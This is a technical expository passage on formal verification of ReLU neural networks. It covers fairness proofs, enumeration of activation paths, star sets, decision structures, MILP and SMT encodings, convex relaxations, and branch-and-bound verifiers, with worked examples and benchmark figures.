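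On the network where only Fairify succeeded, PyCT failed because it relies on starting inputs. It tried all 1,500 of them, and the solver reported that all 15,000 alternative paths were infeasible. Each search could change only the protected attribute of its starting input, so PyCT could not reach a witness whose other attributes had different values.

To remove this restriction, Huang and colleagues built PyFair, which joins two copies of the network. If p stands for the protected attributes, n for the others and C for the original classifier, the combined network computes

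M(p, n, p′) = 1 if C(p, n) ≠ C(p′, n), and 0 otherwise.

Both copies receive the same n, but each has its own protected attributes. The classifier has an unfairness witness exactly when M outputs 1 for some valid input with p ≠ p′. The solver can now vary every attribute. If the constraints encode the network exactly and PyFair exhausts all paths without finding an output of 1, it has proved that no witness exists. Using two copies doubles the number of ReLUs, which squares the maximum number of activation patterns.

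PyFair found witnesses for 15 of 17 networks with several protected attributes. It also tested three networks retrained with other researchers' methods to reduce bias. In random samples, the share of inputs whose label changed with the protected attributes had fallen from 9.33% to between 1.00% and 2.61%, but PyFair still found a witness for all three networks.

Proving fairness was much harder. Huang and colleagues made five networks fair by setting every weight from the protected attribute to zero, so that the attribute could not influence the output. Their fairness is clear from inspecting the weights, but PyFair has to rule out a witness on one path after another. It proved only two of the five fair within 1,800 seconds. One took 40 seconds, and the other took 1,798 seconds and more than 2,000 solver calls.

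## Listing every feasible path

A proof like PyFair's has to cover every feasible path in the input region. Checking a single path only requires solving a linear program, so the hard part is finding all the feasible paths without spending most of the time on infeasible ones.

### Dropping infeasible prefixes

The naive method tests all 2ᴺ combinations of phases. A symbolic execution engine instead builds the patterns one neuron at a time and drops a prefix as soon as it is infeasible. Dropping a prefix of k neurons removes all 2ᴺ⁻ᵏ patterns that begin with it so, for example, an infeasible prefix of two neurons removes a quarter of the combinations.

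The number of feasible prefixes of any given length never exceeds the number of feasible full patterns, because any input that satisfies a prefix also satisfies a full pattern that begins with it. If a network of N neurons has R feasible patterns, the engine therefore extends at most N·R prefixes. Each extension takes two solver calls, one for "on" and one for "off".

Schlüter (2025), in *Towards Formal Explainability*, halves the number of solver calls. When a prefix is feasible, the solver returns an input that satisfies it. That input turns the next neuron either on or off, so one of the two continuations is already known to be feasible and only the other needs a call. Schlüter also recommends following each path to its end before starting another, because this takes less memory and some LP solvers can add a constraint to a problem they have already solved.

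In the six-neuron network, the engine extends 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 and 7 prefixes in turn. This takes 54 solver calls, or 27 if it reuses the inputs, compared with 64 for the naive method. The difference grows quickly with network size. For a network with 40 ReLUs and 10,000 feasible patterns, the engine would need at most 400,000 calls if it reuses inputs, while the naive method would need about 1.1 trillion.

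### Listing once, checking many properties

In *Neural Network Verification with DSE* (2022), Böing, Howar and colleagues measured what this saves. DSE stands for dynamic symbolic execution, the family of methods that includes concolic testing. They translated networks into programs, listed all the feasible paths, and checked a property on each one. Their engine tests feasibility after each layer instead of after each neuron, so it finds infeasible paths a little later but can extend many paths in parallel.

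| ReLUs | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | List all combinations, then test them | unfinished after 5 days |
| 19 | List layer by layer | 5 hours |
| 19 | List layer by layer, in parallel | 50 minutes |
| 38 | List layer by layer, in parallel | 15 hours |
| 38 | Check one property on the listed paths | 5 min 25 s |
| 38 | Check the property on the whole network with MathSAT | 43 minutes |
| 38 | Check the property on the whole network with Z3 | 5.9 days |

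The smaller network has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 combinations. Böing and colleagues report that only about 1% of combinations were feasible in their tests, which would be about 5,200 paths for this network. The share must be far lower for the larger network, because 1% of its 2³⁸ combinations is 2.7 billion paths, and checking them all in 5 minutes and 25 seconds would require more than eight million checks per second.

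For a single property, listing the paths first is slower than using MathSAT, an SMT solver optimized for linear arithmetic. Once the paths are listed, checking each property takes about 37.6 minutes less than with MathSAT, so it takes about 24 properties to make up for the 15 hours of listing. Compared with Z3, listing the paths saves time even for one property. These are elapsed times on a server with 72 processors, and Böing and colleagues call their implementation very unoptimized. The list is valid only for one set of weights, so retraining the network means listing the paths again.

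### Pushing sets through the network

Geometric path enumeration follows the same paths by sending a whole set of inputs through the network and splitting it wherever a ReLU could be either on or off. Tran and colleagues introduced the method, and Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, made it much faster. They represent each set as a star set, which consists of a vector **c**, a matrix **G** and a polytope P, meaning a region bounded by linear inequalities. The star set contains the points

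**c** + **Gα**, for all **α** in P.

At the start, **c** is zero, **G** is the identity matrix and P is the input region, so **α** is simply the network's input. The verifier then updates the star set as follows:

- At an affine layer with weights **W** and biases **b**, it replaces **c** with **Wc** + **b** and **G** with **WG**. P stays the same.
- At ReLU i, the pre-activation is cᵢ + **G**ᵢ**α**, where **G**ᵢ is the i-th row of **G**. The verifier works out which signs this expression can have when **α** is in P.
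- If the pre-activation is never negative, the star set stays as it is. If it is never positive, the verifier sets cᵢ and **G**ᵢ to zero.
- If both signs are possible, the verifier makes two copies. It adds cᵢ + **G**ᵢ**α** ≥ 0 to P in one copy. In the other it adds cᵢ + **G**ᵢ**α** ≤ 0 and sets cᵢ and **G**ᵢ to zero.

After the last layer, an LP solver checks whether the star set contains an unwanted output. A star set holds the same information as the state of a symbolic execution engine, because **c** and **G** give the affine function computed so far, and P gives the path condition and the input limits.

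Suppose the inputs x and y of the six-neuron network lie between −1 and 1. The first layer produces four star sets, one for each quadrant. Neuron 4 then splits only the quadrant where x and y are both positive, which makes five in total. The two patterns that occur only on rays don't need separate star sets, because both copies in a split include the boundary between them.

With star sets, affine maps take only matrix multiplications, and P always remains in the input space, which may have far fewer dimensions than a layer. A simpler design would describe each set by linear inequalities on the current layer's outputs, but affine maps would then take a lot of computation in high dimensions.

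### Making each path cheaper

Bak and colleagues tested their improvements on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. It consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. They checked four properties on every network, for a total of 180 verification queries, with a limit of ten minutes per query.

The basic algorithm solves linear programs at every ReLU to find the possible signs of the pre-activation. Most of the improvements avoid some of these programs:

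- **Bounds.** The verifier computes the minimum and maximum of the pre-activation, instead of copying the star set twice and testing each copy.
- **A concrete point.** The verifier carries one known point along with each star set. The point shows that one sign is possible, so usually a single linear program is enough to check the other. Schlüter's reuse of solver results rests on the same idea.
- **An enclosing zonotope.** A zonotope is a star set in which P is a box. Finding the range of a pre-activation over a box takes only a sum, so the verifier needs a linear program only if this range includes both signs.
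- **Early bounds.** The verifier finds the signs for a whole layer at once. If a neuron cannot change sign in a set, it cannot do so in any part of that set either.
- **Contraction.** After each split, the verifier shrinks the zonotope's box to fit the new constraint.

Neuron 4 shows why contraction helps. In the quadrant where x ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0, its pre-activation is y − x, which is never positive. Over the original box, where x and y each range from −1 to 1, y − x ranges from −2 to 2, so the zonotope bounds don't determine its sign. After contraction to the quadrant, the range is −2 to 0, so the verifier can determine the sign without solving a linear program.

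The table shows the running time in seconds for three of the queries as Bak and colleagues added each improvement.

| Version | Property 3, network 3-2 (safe) | Property 2, network 2-7 (unsafe) | Property 1, network 1-1 (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 578 | over 600 | over 600 |
| Depth-first search | 537 | 506 | over 600 |
| + bounds | 226 | 250 | 399 |
| + concrete point | 117 | 85 | 166 |
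| + zonotope | 53 | 96 | 159 |
| + early bounds | 40 | 78 | 129 |
| + contraction | 36 | 30 | 50 |
| + 12 threads | 8 | 0.9 | 10 |

Depth-first search helps mainly on unsafe networks, because it can reach a counterexample before exploring the other paths. Breadth-first search solved about 90 of the 180 queries within the limit, and depth-first search solved about 120. The final version solved all 180, the slowest in 408 seconds.

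None of these changes reduces the number of paths. On another query, an earlier implementation of the method, NNV, explored 338,600 paths in 12,576 seconds, while the improved version explored the same number in 88 seconds. Paths are also easy to divide among processors, since no path depends on another. One query with 484,555 paths took 655 seconds on a single laptop thread (about 740 paths per second) and about 15 seconds on a 48-core server.

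### Where star sets stop scaling

The verifier has to follow every path even when the outputs are nowhere near the unwanted region. For example, property 1 of ACAS Xu, described in the background section, requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500. On network 1-1 this score never reaches 1, yet enumeration took ten seconds. Neurify, which uses approximate bounds and refines them only where necessary, took 0.1 seconds. Enumeration did better on some harder queries, such as property 2 on network 4-2, where it finished in 125 seconds while Neurify ran out of time.

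The size of the input region also affects the running time. Property 7 covers the whole input space, and the verifier took 5,948 seconds and went through hundreds of millions of paths before it found a violation. Neurify took 804 seconds. Bak and colleagues also tested their tool on image networks with thousands of neurons and hundreds of inputs. It succeeded when the permitted change to the image was small enough, but they consider path enumeration the wrong approach for such networks because the number of paths soon becomes too large.

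Comparing two networks adds further splits. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, wanted to prove that a compressed network stays close to the original. Their method sends a star set through the first network and then, for each resulting path, sends the inputs on that path through the second. At the end, both networks are affine on the same polytope P, so their difference is

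(**c**₁ − **c**₂) + (**G**₁ − **G**₂)**α**,

and linear programs can find its largest value for each output. The exact version took 54,390 seconds, about 15 hours, on nine test cases. Teuber and colleagues then turned to approximations that avoid some of the splits.

Teuber and colleagues also ran into a numerical problem. If compression has only rounded the weights, matching neurons in the two networks split the input space in almost the same place, leaving very thin slivers between the two boundaries. LP solvers that use floating-point arithmetic are unreliable on such small regions. If the solver wrongly reports that a branch is infeasible, the verifier drops every path that continues from it and might miss a counterexample. They therefore confirm with an exact solver that a branch is infeasible before discarding it.

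### Storing the paths as a decision tree

Instead of checking each path and forgetting it, Schlüter and colleagues store all the paths in a typed affine decision structure (TADS). This is a decision tree in which each inner node tests an affine inequality on the input and each leaf holds an affine function. If two subtrees compute the same function, the structure keeps one copy and both branches lead to it. For the six-neuron network, four tests are enough:

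```
if x > 0:
    if y > 0:
        if y > x: return -x
        else:     return -y
    else:         return -y
else:
    if y > 0:     return 0
    else:         return -y
```

Three of the five paths end in −y, so the structure needs only three leaves.

Sharing is less often possible in trained networks. The inequality for a neuron in a later layer depends on the phases of neurons in earlier layers, and Schlüter and colleagues point out that two such inequalities will almost certainly differ. In the worst case, the structure is exponentially larger than the network.

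In return, a TADS supports operations that are awkward on the network itself. Subtracting one TADS from another gives a third that shows where the two networks differ and by how much. Schlüter and colleagues trained two small networks on a continuous version of exclusive or, which should return 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The outputs differed by more than 0.3 in only eight regions, all near the centre of the input square. After the researchers converted the outputs to labels, the networks agreed at the centre and disagreed mainly along the borders between the classes. The TADS for the difference in outputs was about twice as large as the originals, although it can be as large as the product of their sizes.

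In *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (2023), Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues applied the method to MNIST digits. To test robustness, they restrict the typed affine decision structure (TADS) to a small cube around an image, delete the paths that become infeasible, and check whether all remaining paths give the same label. If the labels differ, the TADS describes every misclassified input in the cube, whereas most verifiers return a single counterexample.

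Direct conversion typically produced too many paths, so Nolte and colleagues reduced the number of inputs with principal component analysis (PCA). This technique replaces the 784 pixels with a few weighted sums that preserve as much of the variation between images as possible. Sixteen sums are enough to reconstruct recognizable digits. They used PCA in two ways:

- They kept the original network but analysed only images that the sums can reconstruct exactly. This can find adversarial examples, but it cannot prove that none exist, because it ignores all other images.
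- They changed the network so that it applies PCA to every image first. A proof then covers all 784-pixel images, but it applies to the changed network, which is slightly less accurate.

Even with these reductions, Nolte and colleagues describe the method as suitable for medium-sized problems and less scalable than the leading verifiers. Schlüter and Nolte note that most networks of interest have at least 100 neurons, and they consider listing every region infeasible at that size. They propose partial structures, in which a path can stop at any layer. The leaf at the end of the path stores that layer's values as an affine function of the input, and a pointer to the next program statement. A user can later extend the paths of interest and leave the rest unexplored.

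### Walking from region to region

A search can also start in the activation region of a known input and move outwards. It flips the phase of one neuron at a time, keeps the other phases, and uses a linear program to test whether the new pattern is feasible. It then repeats this from each new feasible pattern. For almost all weights, this reaches every full-dimensional region, because neighbouring regions differ in the phase of a single neuron.

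The six-neuron network is an exception. From 110110, the search can flip neuron 1 or neuron 4, which leads to 010110 and 110010, but then it stops without finding the other four of the seven patterns. To cross the x-axis, it would have to flip neurons 2, 3, 5 and 6 together. A search can instead compute the region's boundary, step just across it and run the network on the new point to read off the pattern. This reaches the two regions below the axis but still misses the two patterns that occur only on rays.

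Such a walk finds the regions around the starting input first, so it suits questions about small changes to one image. If the network has few inputs, a region typically has few neighbours, by Gaines and Bi's theorem on faces, but the search still has to test all N neurons to find them. It also has to store every pattern it has visited, because it can reach the same region from several neighbours. A tree search needs no such record because its branches never rejoin.

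Listing every region is impractical even for fairly small networks. Bak and colleagues reached a rate of 740 regions per second on one laptop thread. At that rate, listing the estimated 1.5 × 10¹² regions of Gaines and Bi's house-price network would take about 64 years.

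## Merging paths instead of listing them

Like neural networks, programs often have too many paths to list, so symbolic execution engines reduce the number by merging states. When two paths reach the same line of code, the engine combines their states into one and continues from there. Verifiers for neural networks can similarly merge the two phases of a ReLU. They either keep both phases in one formula, which is exact but hard to solve, or replace them with one simpler set, which is easy to analyse but less precise.

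### Merging states in programs

The example program in the background section sets r to x − y if x > y and leaves it at 0 otherwise. An engine that forks at this if-statement has two states when it reaches the next line:

- α > β, with r = α − β
- α ≤ β, with r = 0

The engine merges the two paths by joining their conditions with "or" and storing r as an if-then-else expression. The path condition becomes "α > β or α ≤ β", which is always true. The value of r becomes ite(α > β, α − β, 0), which means α − β if α > β and 0 otherwise. Execution now forks only at the test r > 5, as it does when the program uses a built-in max operation.

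*Efficient State Merging in Symbolic Execution* (Kuznetsov, Kinder and colleagues, 2012) emphasizes that a merged state in symbolic execution has to represent the original states exactly. Many static analysers, which examine a program without running it, are less strict. If a variable is 0 on one path and 5 on another, an interval-based analyser records only that it lies between 0 and 5. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) explains that this kind of approximation is sound, because it includes everything the program can do, but can cause false alarms. In this example, the analyser might warn about an error that occurs only when the variable is 3.

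Exact merging adds "or" to the formulas, which makes them harder for SMT solvers to solve. It can also add solver calls. In an example from Kuznetsov and colleagues, a variable is 1 on one path and 2 on the other. If the paths stay separate, the engine can compare each number with a known limit directly. After a merge, the variable is an if-then-else expression, and the same comparison needs the solver.

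They therefore estimate how many later branches depend on the variables that differ between two states, and merge the states only if that number is low. They estimate that in one-hour runs on the GNU core utilities, a collection of standard Unix commands, their tool explored up to 10¹¹ times as many paths as the same engine without merging. It explored fewer paths on 14 of the utilities.

Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues (2014) introduced veritesting in *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting*. It merges stretches of code into one formula. They demonstrated it on a program that counts how often the letter B occurs in 100 characters and fails if the count is exactly 75. The program has 2¹⁰⁰ paths, about 2⁷⁸ of which reach the error. After merging, the count is in effect a sum of 100 if-then-else expressions. Veritesting found the error in 47 seconds, while four other engines, including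 one that used Kuznetsov and colleagues' merging, did not find it within an hour. On 1,023 Linux programs, veritesting raised the number of bugs found from 76 to 148. It also raised the solver's share of the running time from 19% to 63%.

Repeated merging can make expressions very large. *State Merging with Quantifiers in Symbolic Execution* (Trabish, Shoham and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop that can end in about m different states, so the merged expression has size at least m. If a second loop of the same kind uses that expression and the engine merges again, the size grows to at least m². Encodings of neural networks usually avoid this growth by giving each neuron's output its own variable.

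The two branches of a ReLU's if-statement meet again immediately, so an engine could merge paths after every neuron. But in a fully connected network, each output feeds every neuron in the next layer, so later tests nearly always depend on merged values, which is when merging helps least in ordinary programs.

### Keeping both phases in one formula

A network with two ReLUs is enough to compare the different kinds of merging. It has one input x between −1 and 1, and computes

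p = max(0, x), q = max(0, −x), y = p − q.

If x is positive, then p = x and q = 0. If x is negative, then p = 0 and q = −x. Either way y = x, so y − x is always 0. Suppose we want to prove the weaker property y − x ≤ ¼.

A MILP encoding represents each ReLU's phase by a variable that must be 0 or 1. Let z be a ReLU's pre-activation and p its output, and suppose we already know that z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The constraints are:

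- p ≥ 0
- p ≥ z
- p ≤ z − l(1 − a)
- p ≤ u·a
- a is 0 or 1

If a = 1, the third constraint becomes p ≤ z. Together with p ≥ z this gives p = z, and p ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0. The fourth constraint becomes p ≤ u, which already holds. If a = 0, the fourth constraint and p ≥ 0 give p = 0, and p ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. The third constraint becomes p ≤ z − l, which already holds. So a is the neuron's entry in the activation pattern, except that it can take either value when z = 0.

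*SART* (2026) credits this encoding to Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* proves that the constraints allow exactly the pairs (z, p) with p = max(0, z). Writing these constraints for every ReLU and adding the equations for the affine layers encodes the whole network exactly, provided the bounds l and u are correct.

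In the example, l = −1 and u = 1 for both ReLUs. Let a be the phase variable for p and b the one for q. The four combinations work out as follows:

| a | b | Possible inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | x ≥ 0 | y = x |
| 0 | 1 | x ≤ 0 | y = x |
| 1 | 1 | x = 0 | y = 0 |
| 0 | 0 | x = 0 | y = 0 |

In every row y − x = 0, so a MILP solver asked to maximize y − x returns 0, which proves the property.

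A ReLU needs a phase variable only if it is unstable, meaning the known bounds l ≤ z ≤ u on its pre-activation z allow both phases. If l ≥ 0, the verifier can write the output as p = z, and if u ≤ 0, it can write p = 0. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) notes that the number of phase variables left to decide therefore equals the number of unstable neurons.

An SMT encoding states the two cases directly:

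(z > 0 and p = z) or (z ≤ 0 and p = 0).

This is equivalent to p = ite(z > 0, z, 0), the expression that a symbolic execution engine would produce by merging. The formula for the network uses "and" to join one such statement per ReLU, and it does not require the bounds l and u.

Hybrid zonotopes express the same choice geometrically. A hybrid zonotope is a zonotope with added linear equations and some variables that can only be −1 or 1. With k of these binary variables, it is a union of up to 2ᵏ convex pieces. Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023) proved in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* that a network with N ReLUs needs only N binary variables, 4N continuous ones and 3N equations, plus the variables for the input.

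They trained a network with two inputs and 40 ReLUs to approximate cos(x₁) + sin(x₂). The 40 binary variables, one per ReLU, have about 1.1 trillion combinations, but only 829 satisfy the equations, one for each feasible activation pattern. This is close to 821, the maximum number of regions for a single layer of 40 neurons with two inputs.

The hybrid zonotope describes the relation between inputs and outputs, so a user can build it once and apply it to different input regions. Building it is easy because its size grows only linearly with the network's size. But Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, note that checking a property still requires solving a MILP problem. In PyRAT, their verification tool, the method works only on small networks for now.

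### Replacing both phases with one convex set

A relaxation replaces the exact behaviour of a ReLU with simpler constraints that allow every real behaviour and possibly some impossible ones. If a property holds for every point that satisfies the relaxed constraints, it also holds for the network.

The simplest relaxation tracks an interval for each value separately. In the example, p and q each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 1. Subtracting x, which also lies between −1 and 1, gives a range of −2 to 2 for y − x. To reach 2, p would have to be 1 while x is −1, which is impossible. Interval arithmetic includes this case because it doesn't record how the values depend on each other. Lemesle and colleagues note that it even gives a range of −2 to 2 for x − x. Interval arithmetic is fast, though, taking only about twice as many operations as running the network.

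The triangle relaxation keeps the link between a ReLU's input and its output. The graph of p = max(0, z) between l and u is a bent line, and the smallest convex set that contains it is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Three inequalities describe it:

p ≥ 0, p ≥ z and p ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

We get the same triangle from the MILP encoding if we let a be any number from 0 to 1. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof. For a fixed z, the upper limit u·a rises with a, while the upper limit z − l(1 − a) falls. The largest possible p is therefore u(z − l)/(u − l), where the two limits are equal at a = (z − l)/(u − l). *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) derives this relaxation in the same way and calls it the Planet relaxation.

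In the example, the upper limits are p ≤ (x + 1)/2 and q ≤ (1 − x)/2. An LP solver finds that y − x is largest at x = 0, with p = ½ and q = 0, so the upper bound is ½. By symmetry, the lower bound is −½. This range is much narrower than the one from intervals, but it still does not prove that y − x ≤ ¼. The solver's solution has a = ½, as if the first ReLU were half on, which no real input produces.

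The bound of ½ can also be derived by hand. Since q ≥ 0 and q ≥ −x, we have q ≥ −λx for any λ from 0 to 1. Combining this with p ≤ (x + 1)/2 gives

y − x = p − q − x ≤ ½ + (λ − ½)x.

Setting λ = ½ cancels the term in x and gives a bound of ½. DeepPoly, a faster method that Liao and colleagues describe, uses only one of the two lower limits for each ReLU. This is equivalent to setting λ to 0 or 1, and either value gives a bound of 1.

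The zonotope relaxation uses a parallelogram that contains the triangle. PyRAT's formula gives

p = x/2 + ¼ + ε₁/4 and q = −x/2 + ¼ + ε₂/4,

where ε₁ and ε₂ are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. Subtracting cancels x and leaves y − x = (ε₁ − ε₂)/4, which again lies between −½ and ½. The parallelogram does include some impossible negative outputs, so on other problems it can give a wider range than the triangle. PyRAT can remove them by adding the constraints p ≥ 0 and p ≥ z.

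Star sets can also use the triangle. When a ReLU could be either on or off, the exact method in the previous section splits the star set in two. The approximate method instead keeps a single set, and the verifier adds a variable for the ReLU's output and the triangle's three inequalities to the polytope P. The number of sets therefore never grows, but P gains a dimension for every unstable neuron.

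The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU. The example loses precision because the verifier relaxes the two ReLUs separately, which allows p = ½ and q = 0 at the same input. All combinations of x, p and q that can actually occur satisfy p − q = x. Every point in the smallest convex set containing them does too, so relaxing both ReLUs together would prove the property.

Such joint sets can become very complicated. *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) computes one that encloses all the inputs scoring above a threshold for a network with two inputs and only 20 ReLUs. Describing that set took 2,047 variables and 1,792 constraints.

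Sometimes the verifier can avoid the problem by rewriting the network. Many image networks have layers that take the maximum of several numbers, and one way to express this with ReLUs is

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b).

The last two terms match the example network and always add up to b. Lemesle and colleagues therefore use max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, which needs one ReLU instead of three and avoids the loss of precision.

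### How the error grows through the layers

Intervals are often exact in the first layer and become too wide after that. Liao and colleagues show this with a network whose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between −1 and 1. Two first-layer neurons have pre-activations between −2 and 2, and each of these limits is reached by some input. The interval for a neuron in the second layer has an upper limit of 6, which the neuron could reach only if both first-layer neurons equalled 2. The first equals 2 only when x₂ = 1 and the second only when x₂ = −1, so no input produces 6.

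The triangle relaxation also loses precision from layer to layer. Suppose we connect several copies of the example network in a row, so that each copy's output is the next one's input. The final output y still equals x, but the upper bound on y − x rises with each copy:

| Copies | True value of y − x | Upper bound, triangle | Upper bound, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.83 | 2 |
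| 3 | 0 | 1.08 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.85 | 2 |

With two copies, the worst case is at x = −⅓. The relaxation allows the first copy to return 0, an error of ⅓. It then allows the second copy to return ½ from an input of 0, for a total error of ⅚. These bounds come from a linear program that includes the constraints of every layer, so adding up each layer's separate error would give a higher bound. After ten copies, the triangle relaxation is hardly better than interval bounds.

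Errors in early layers can also make later neurons look unstable. Suppose we add a neuron that computes max(0, y − x − ¼) to the single-copy network. Its pre-activation is always −¼, so it is always off. The triangle relaxation only shows that the pre-activation lies between −¾ and ¼, so the verifier has to treat the neuron as unstable and relax it too, which adds more error.

Bounds matter for exact encodings too. With l = −10 and u = 10 for both ReLUs in the example, the MILP encoding would still be exact, but its relaxation would allow y − x to be as large as 5 instead of ½. MILP solvers rely on this relaxation during their search, which is why *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* stresses that solving the problem in reasonable time depends on the bounds.

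### Cost and guarantees compared with enumeration

A lossless encoding postpones the choice between phases until the solver runs. A MILP solver typically begins by letting every phase variable take any value from 0 to 1, which gives the triangle relaxation. If the result does not settle the question, the solver picks a variable, fixes it at 0 and then at 1, and solves both versions. Each of these splits is a fork like those in symbolic execution, but it happens inside the solver.

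In the example, the first linear program gives an upper bound of ½, with a = ½. If the solver fixes a at 0, then p = 0 and y − x = −q − x, which is at most 0 because q ≥ −x. If it fixes a at 1, then p = x and y − x = −q, which is also at most 0. Three linear programs therefore prove the property without the solver fixing b. A solver can settle many patterns at once this way. In the worst case, it still has to check exponentially many combinations, and Avgerinos and colleagues make the same point about merged formulas for programs.

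Liao and colleagues tested exact methods on an MNIST network with five layers of 100 ReLUs. They allowed 10,000 seconds per image to determine whether changing each pixel by up to 0.026 could alter the label. A full MILP encoding proved 40% of the images safe, Marabou (a successor to Reluplex) proved 28%, and nnenum, a tool based on star sets, proved the most, at 49%. Attacks showed that at most 90% of the images could be safe, so many remained undecided.

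The main methods compare as follows:

| Method | What the verifier solves | Range of y − x in the example | If it finds a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | At least one linear program per feasible path | 0 | The violation is real |
| MILP or SMT encoding | One problem with an either/or choice for each unstable neuron | 0 | The violation is real |
| Triangle relaxation | One linear program per bound | −½ to ½ | The violation may be false |
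| Intervals | Simple arithmetic | −2 to 2 | The violation may be false |

Enumeration and lossless merging give the same guarantee, but they suit different tasks. A verifier can reuse a list of paths for further properties. A merged formula is quick to write, but the solver has to search the paths again for each new property.

A relaxation gives a weaker guarantee in exchange for speed. LP solvers can handle the triangle relaxation in polynomial time, however many activation patterns are feasible. If the bound is good enough, the proof covers every input in the region, just as an exact proof would. Otherwise, the verifier has to check whether the apparent violation is real. In the example, the triangle's worst case is at x = 0, but running the network there gives y − x = 0, so the property holds at that input. The verifier has not ruled out violations at other inputs, so the result is "unknown".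 PyRAT therefore also looks for real counterexamples by trying random inputs and adversarial attacks. To turn the remaining "unknown" results into proofs, a verifier has to recover some of the lost precision, for instance by splitting some unstable neurons into their two phases.

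## Splitting only the neurons that matter

Branch and bound combines merging with enumeration. The verifier first relaxes all the unstable neurons, which covers every path at once, and computes a bound on the output. It forks only if that bound is too loose, and then on a single neuron. The search for a verification query goes as follows:

1. Take a subproblem, which at the start is the whole query, and compute bounds on every pre-activation and on the output.
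2. If the bounds rule out every unwanted output, discard the subproblem.
3. Otherwise, run the network on the input where the relaxation looks worst. If the output really is unwanted, stop and report SAT.
4. If not, choose a neuron that is still unstable and split the subproblem in two, with the neuron on in one half and off in the other.
5. Repeat until no subproblem is left, then report UNSAT.

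In the example from the previous section, p = max(0, x), q = max(0, −x) and y = p − q, and the verifier is trying to prove that y − x ≤ ¼ for x between −1 and 1. The triangle relaxation gives a bound of only ½, and its worst case is a false alarm, so the verifier has to split a neuron.

Suppose it splits p. This fixes the sign of x, so the new bounds determine whether q is active in each half, without a second split. In each half y equals x exactly, and the bound on y − x drops to 0. The search tree has only a root and two leaves.

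Elsaleh and colleagues call the list of phases fixed so far a decision trail. It resembles the path condition of a half-finished run, except that the verifier can fix neurons in any order. The verifier relaxes the neurons it has not yet fixed, so it can start with one in the last layer if that helps most.

Each split fixes at least one unstable neuron as active or inactive. Once no unstable neurons remain, the subproblem follows a single path and a linear program solves it exactly. With exact arithmetic and enough time, the search therefore always ends with a correct SAT or UNSAT result.

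### What determines the size of the tree

If k neurons are unstable at the root, the tree has at most 2ᵏ leaves, no matter how many other neurons are stable there. The tree can be far smaller, depending on how the neurons are connected and how far the true worst case is from the limit set by the property.

Suppose we connect ten copies of the example network in a row. All 20 neurons are unstable, and the triangle relaxation gives a bound of 1.85 on y − x. Splitting the first neuron fixes the sign of x. The bound computation carries that sign through all ten copies and determines whether each of the other 19 neurons is on or off, so the tree still has only two leaves. If we instead split the first neuron of the last copy and left the other bounds unchanged, the half where that neuron is on would still have a bound of 1.81, and the 18 neurons in the first nine copies would still be unstable.

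Now suppose we place 20 copies side by side, each with its own input, and let S be the sum of their values of y − x. The true value of S is always 0. The relaxation allows ½ per copy, for a bound of 10, and a split removes the error of only one copy. To prove S ≤ c, the verifier has to keep splitting on every branch until the remaining error is at most c:

| Property to prove | Splits on each branch | Leaves |
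|---|---|---|
| S ≤ 10 | 0 | 1 |
| S ≤ 9 | 2 | 4 |
| S ≤ 5 | 10 | 1,024 |
| S ≤ 1 | 18 | 262,144 |
| S ≤ 0 | 20 | 1,048,576 |

In every row, the network has 40 unstable neurons and full enumeration would follow 1,048,576 paths. Branch and bound does as much work only when there is no slack.

The number of unstable neurons also depends on how a network is written. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe ReluSplitter, a tool that makes stable neurons unstable without changing the function the network computes, so the same property becomes harder to verify. Its developers use it to make new benchmarks from old ones that have become too easy.

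Some training methods penalize a network for wide interval bounds. A narrower interval is less likely to contain zero, so more neurons are stable. This makes proofs easier but doesn't remove the need for search. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained with a method based on interval bounds. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, alpha-beta-CROWN, a leading verifier, timed out on 1.32% to 14.33% of 10,000 test images, depending on the network. Widening one of the networks raised its ordinary accuracy from 83.54% to 85.37%, but timeouts rose from 6.58% to 14.33%, and the share of images with a proven correct label fell from 66.04% to 60.28%.

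### From Reluplex to bound propagation

Reluplex, published in 2017, splits neurons selectively. It extends the simplex method for linear programs by giving each ReLU separate input and output variables, whose values may temporarily violate the ReLU function. When they do, the solver changes one to fit the other, and it splits the neuron only if the same ReLU keeps needing repair. In the original experiments on the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished.

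Marabou, an SMT-based verifier that runs on ordinary processors, followed in 2019 and is still under active development. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) credit Bunel and colleagues with a unified description of verification as branch and bound, and count both SMT-based tools and the newer bound-propagation tools as instances of it.

alpha-beta-CROWN belongs to the newer group. Instead of solving a linear program for each subproblem, it passes linear inequalities through the network layer by layer. This consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can handle many subproblems at the same time.

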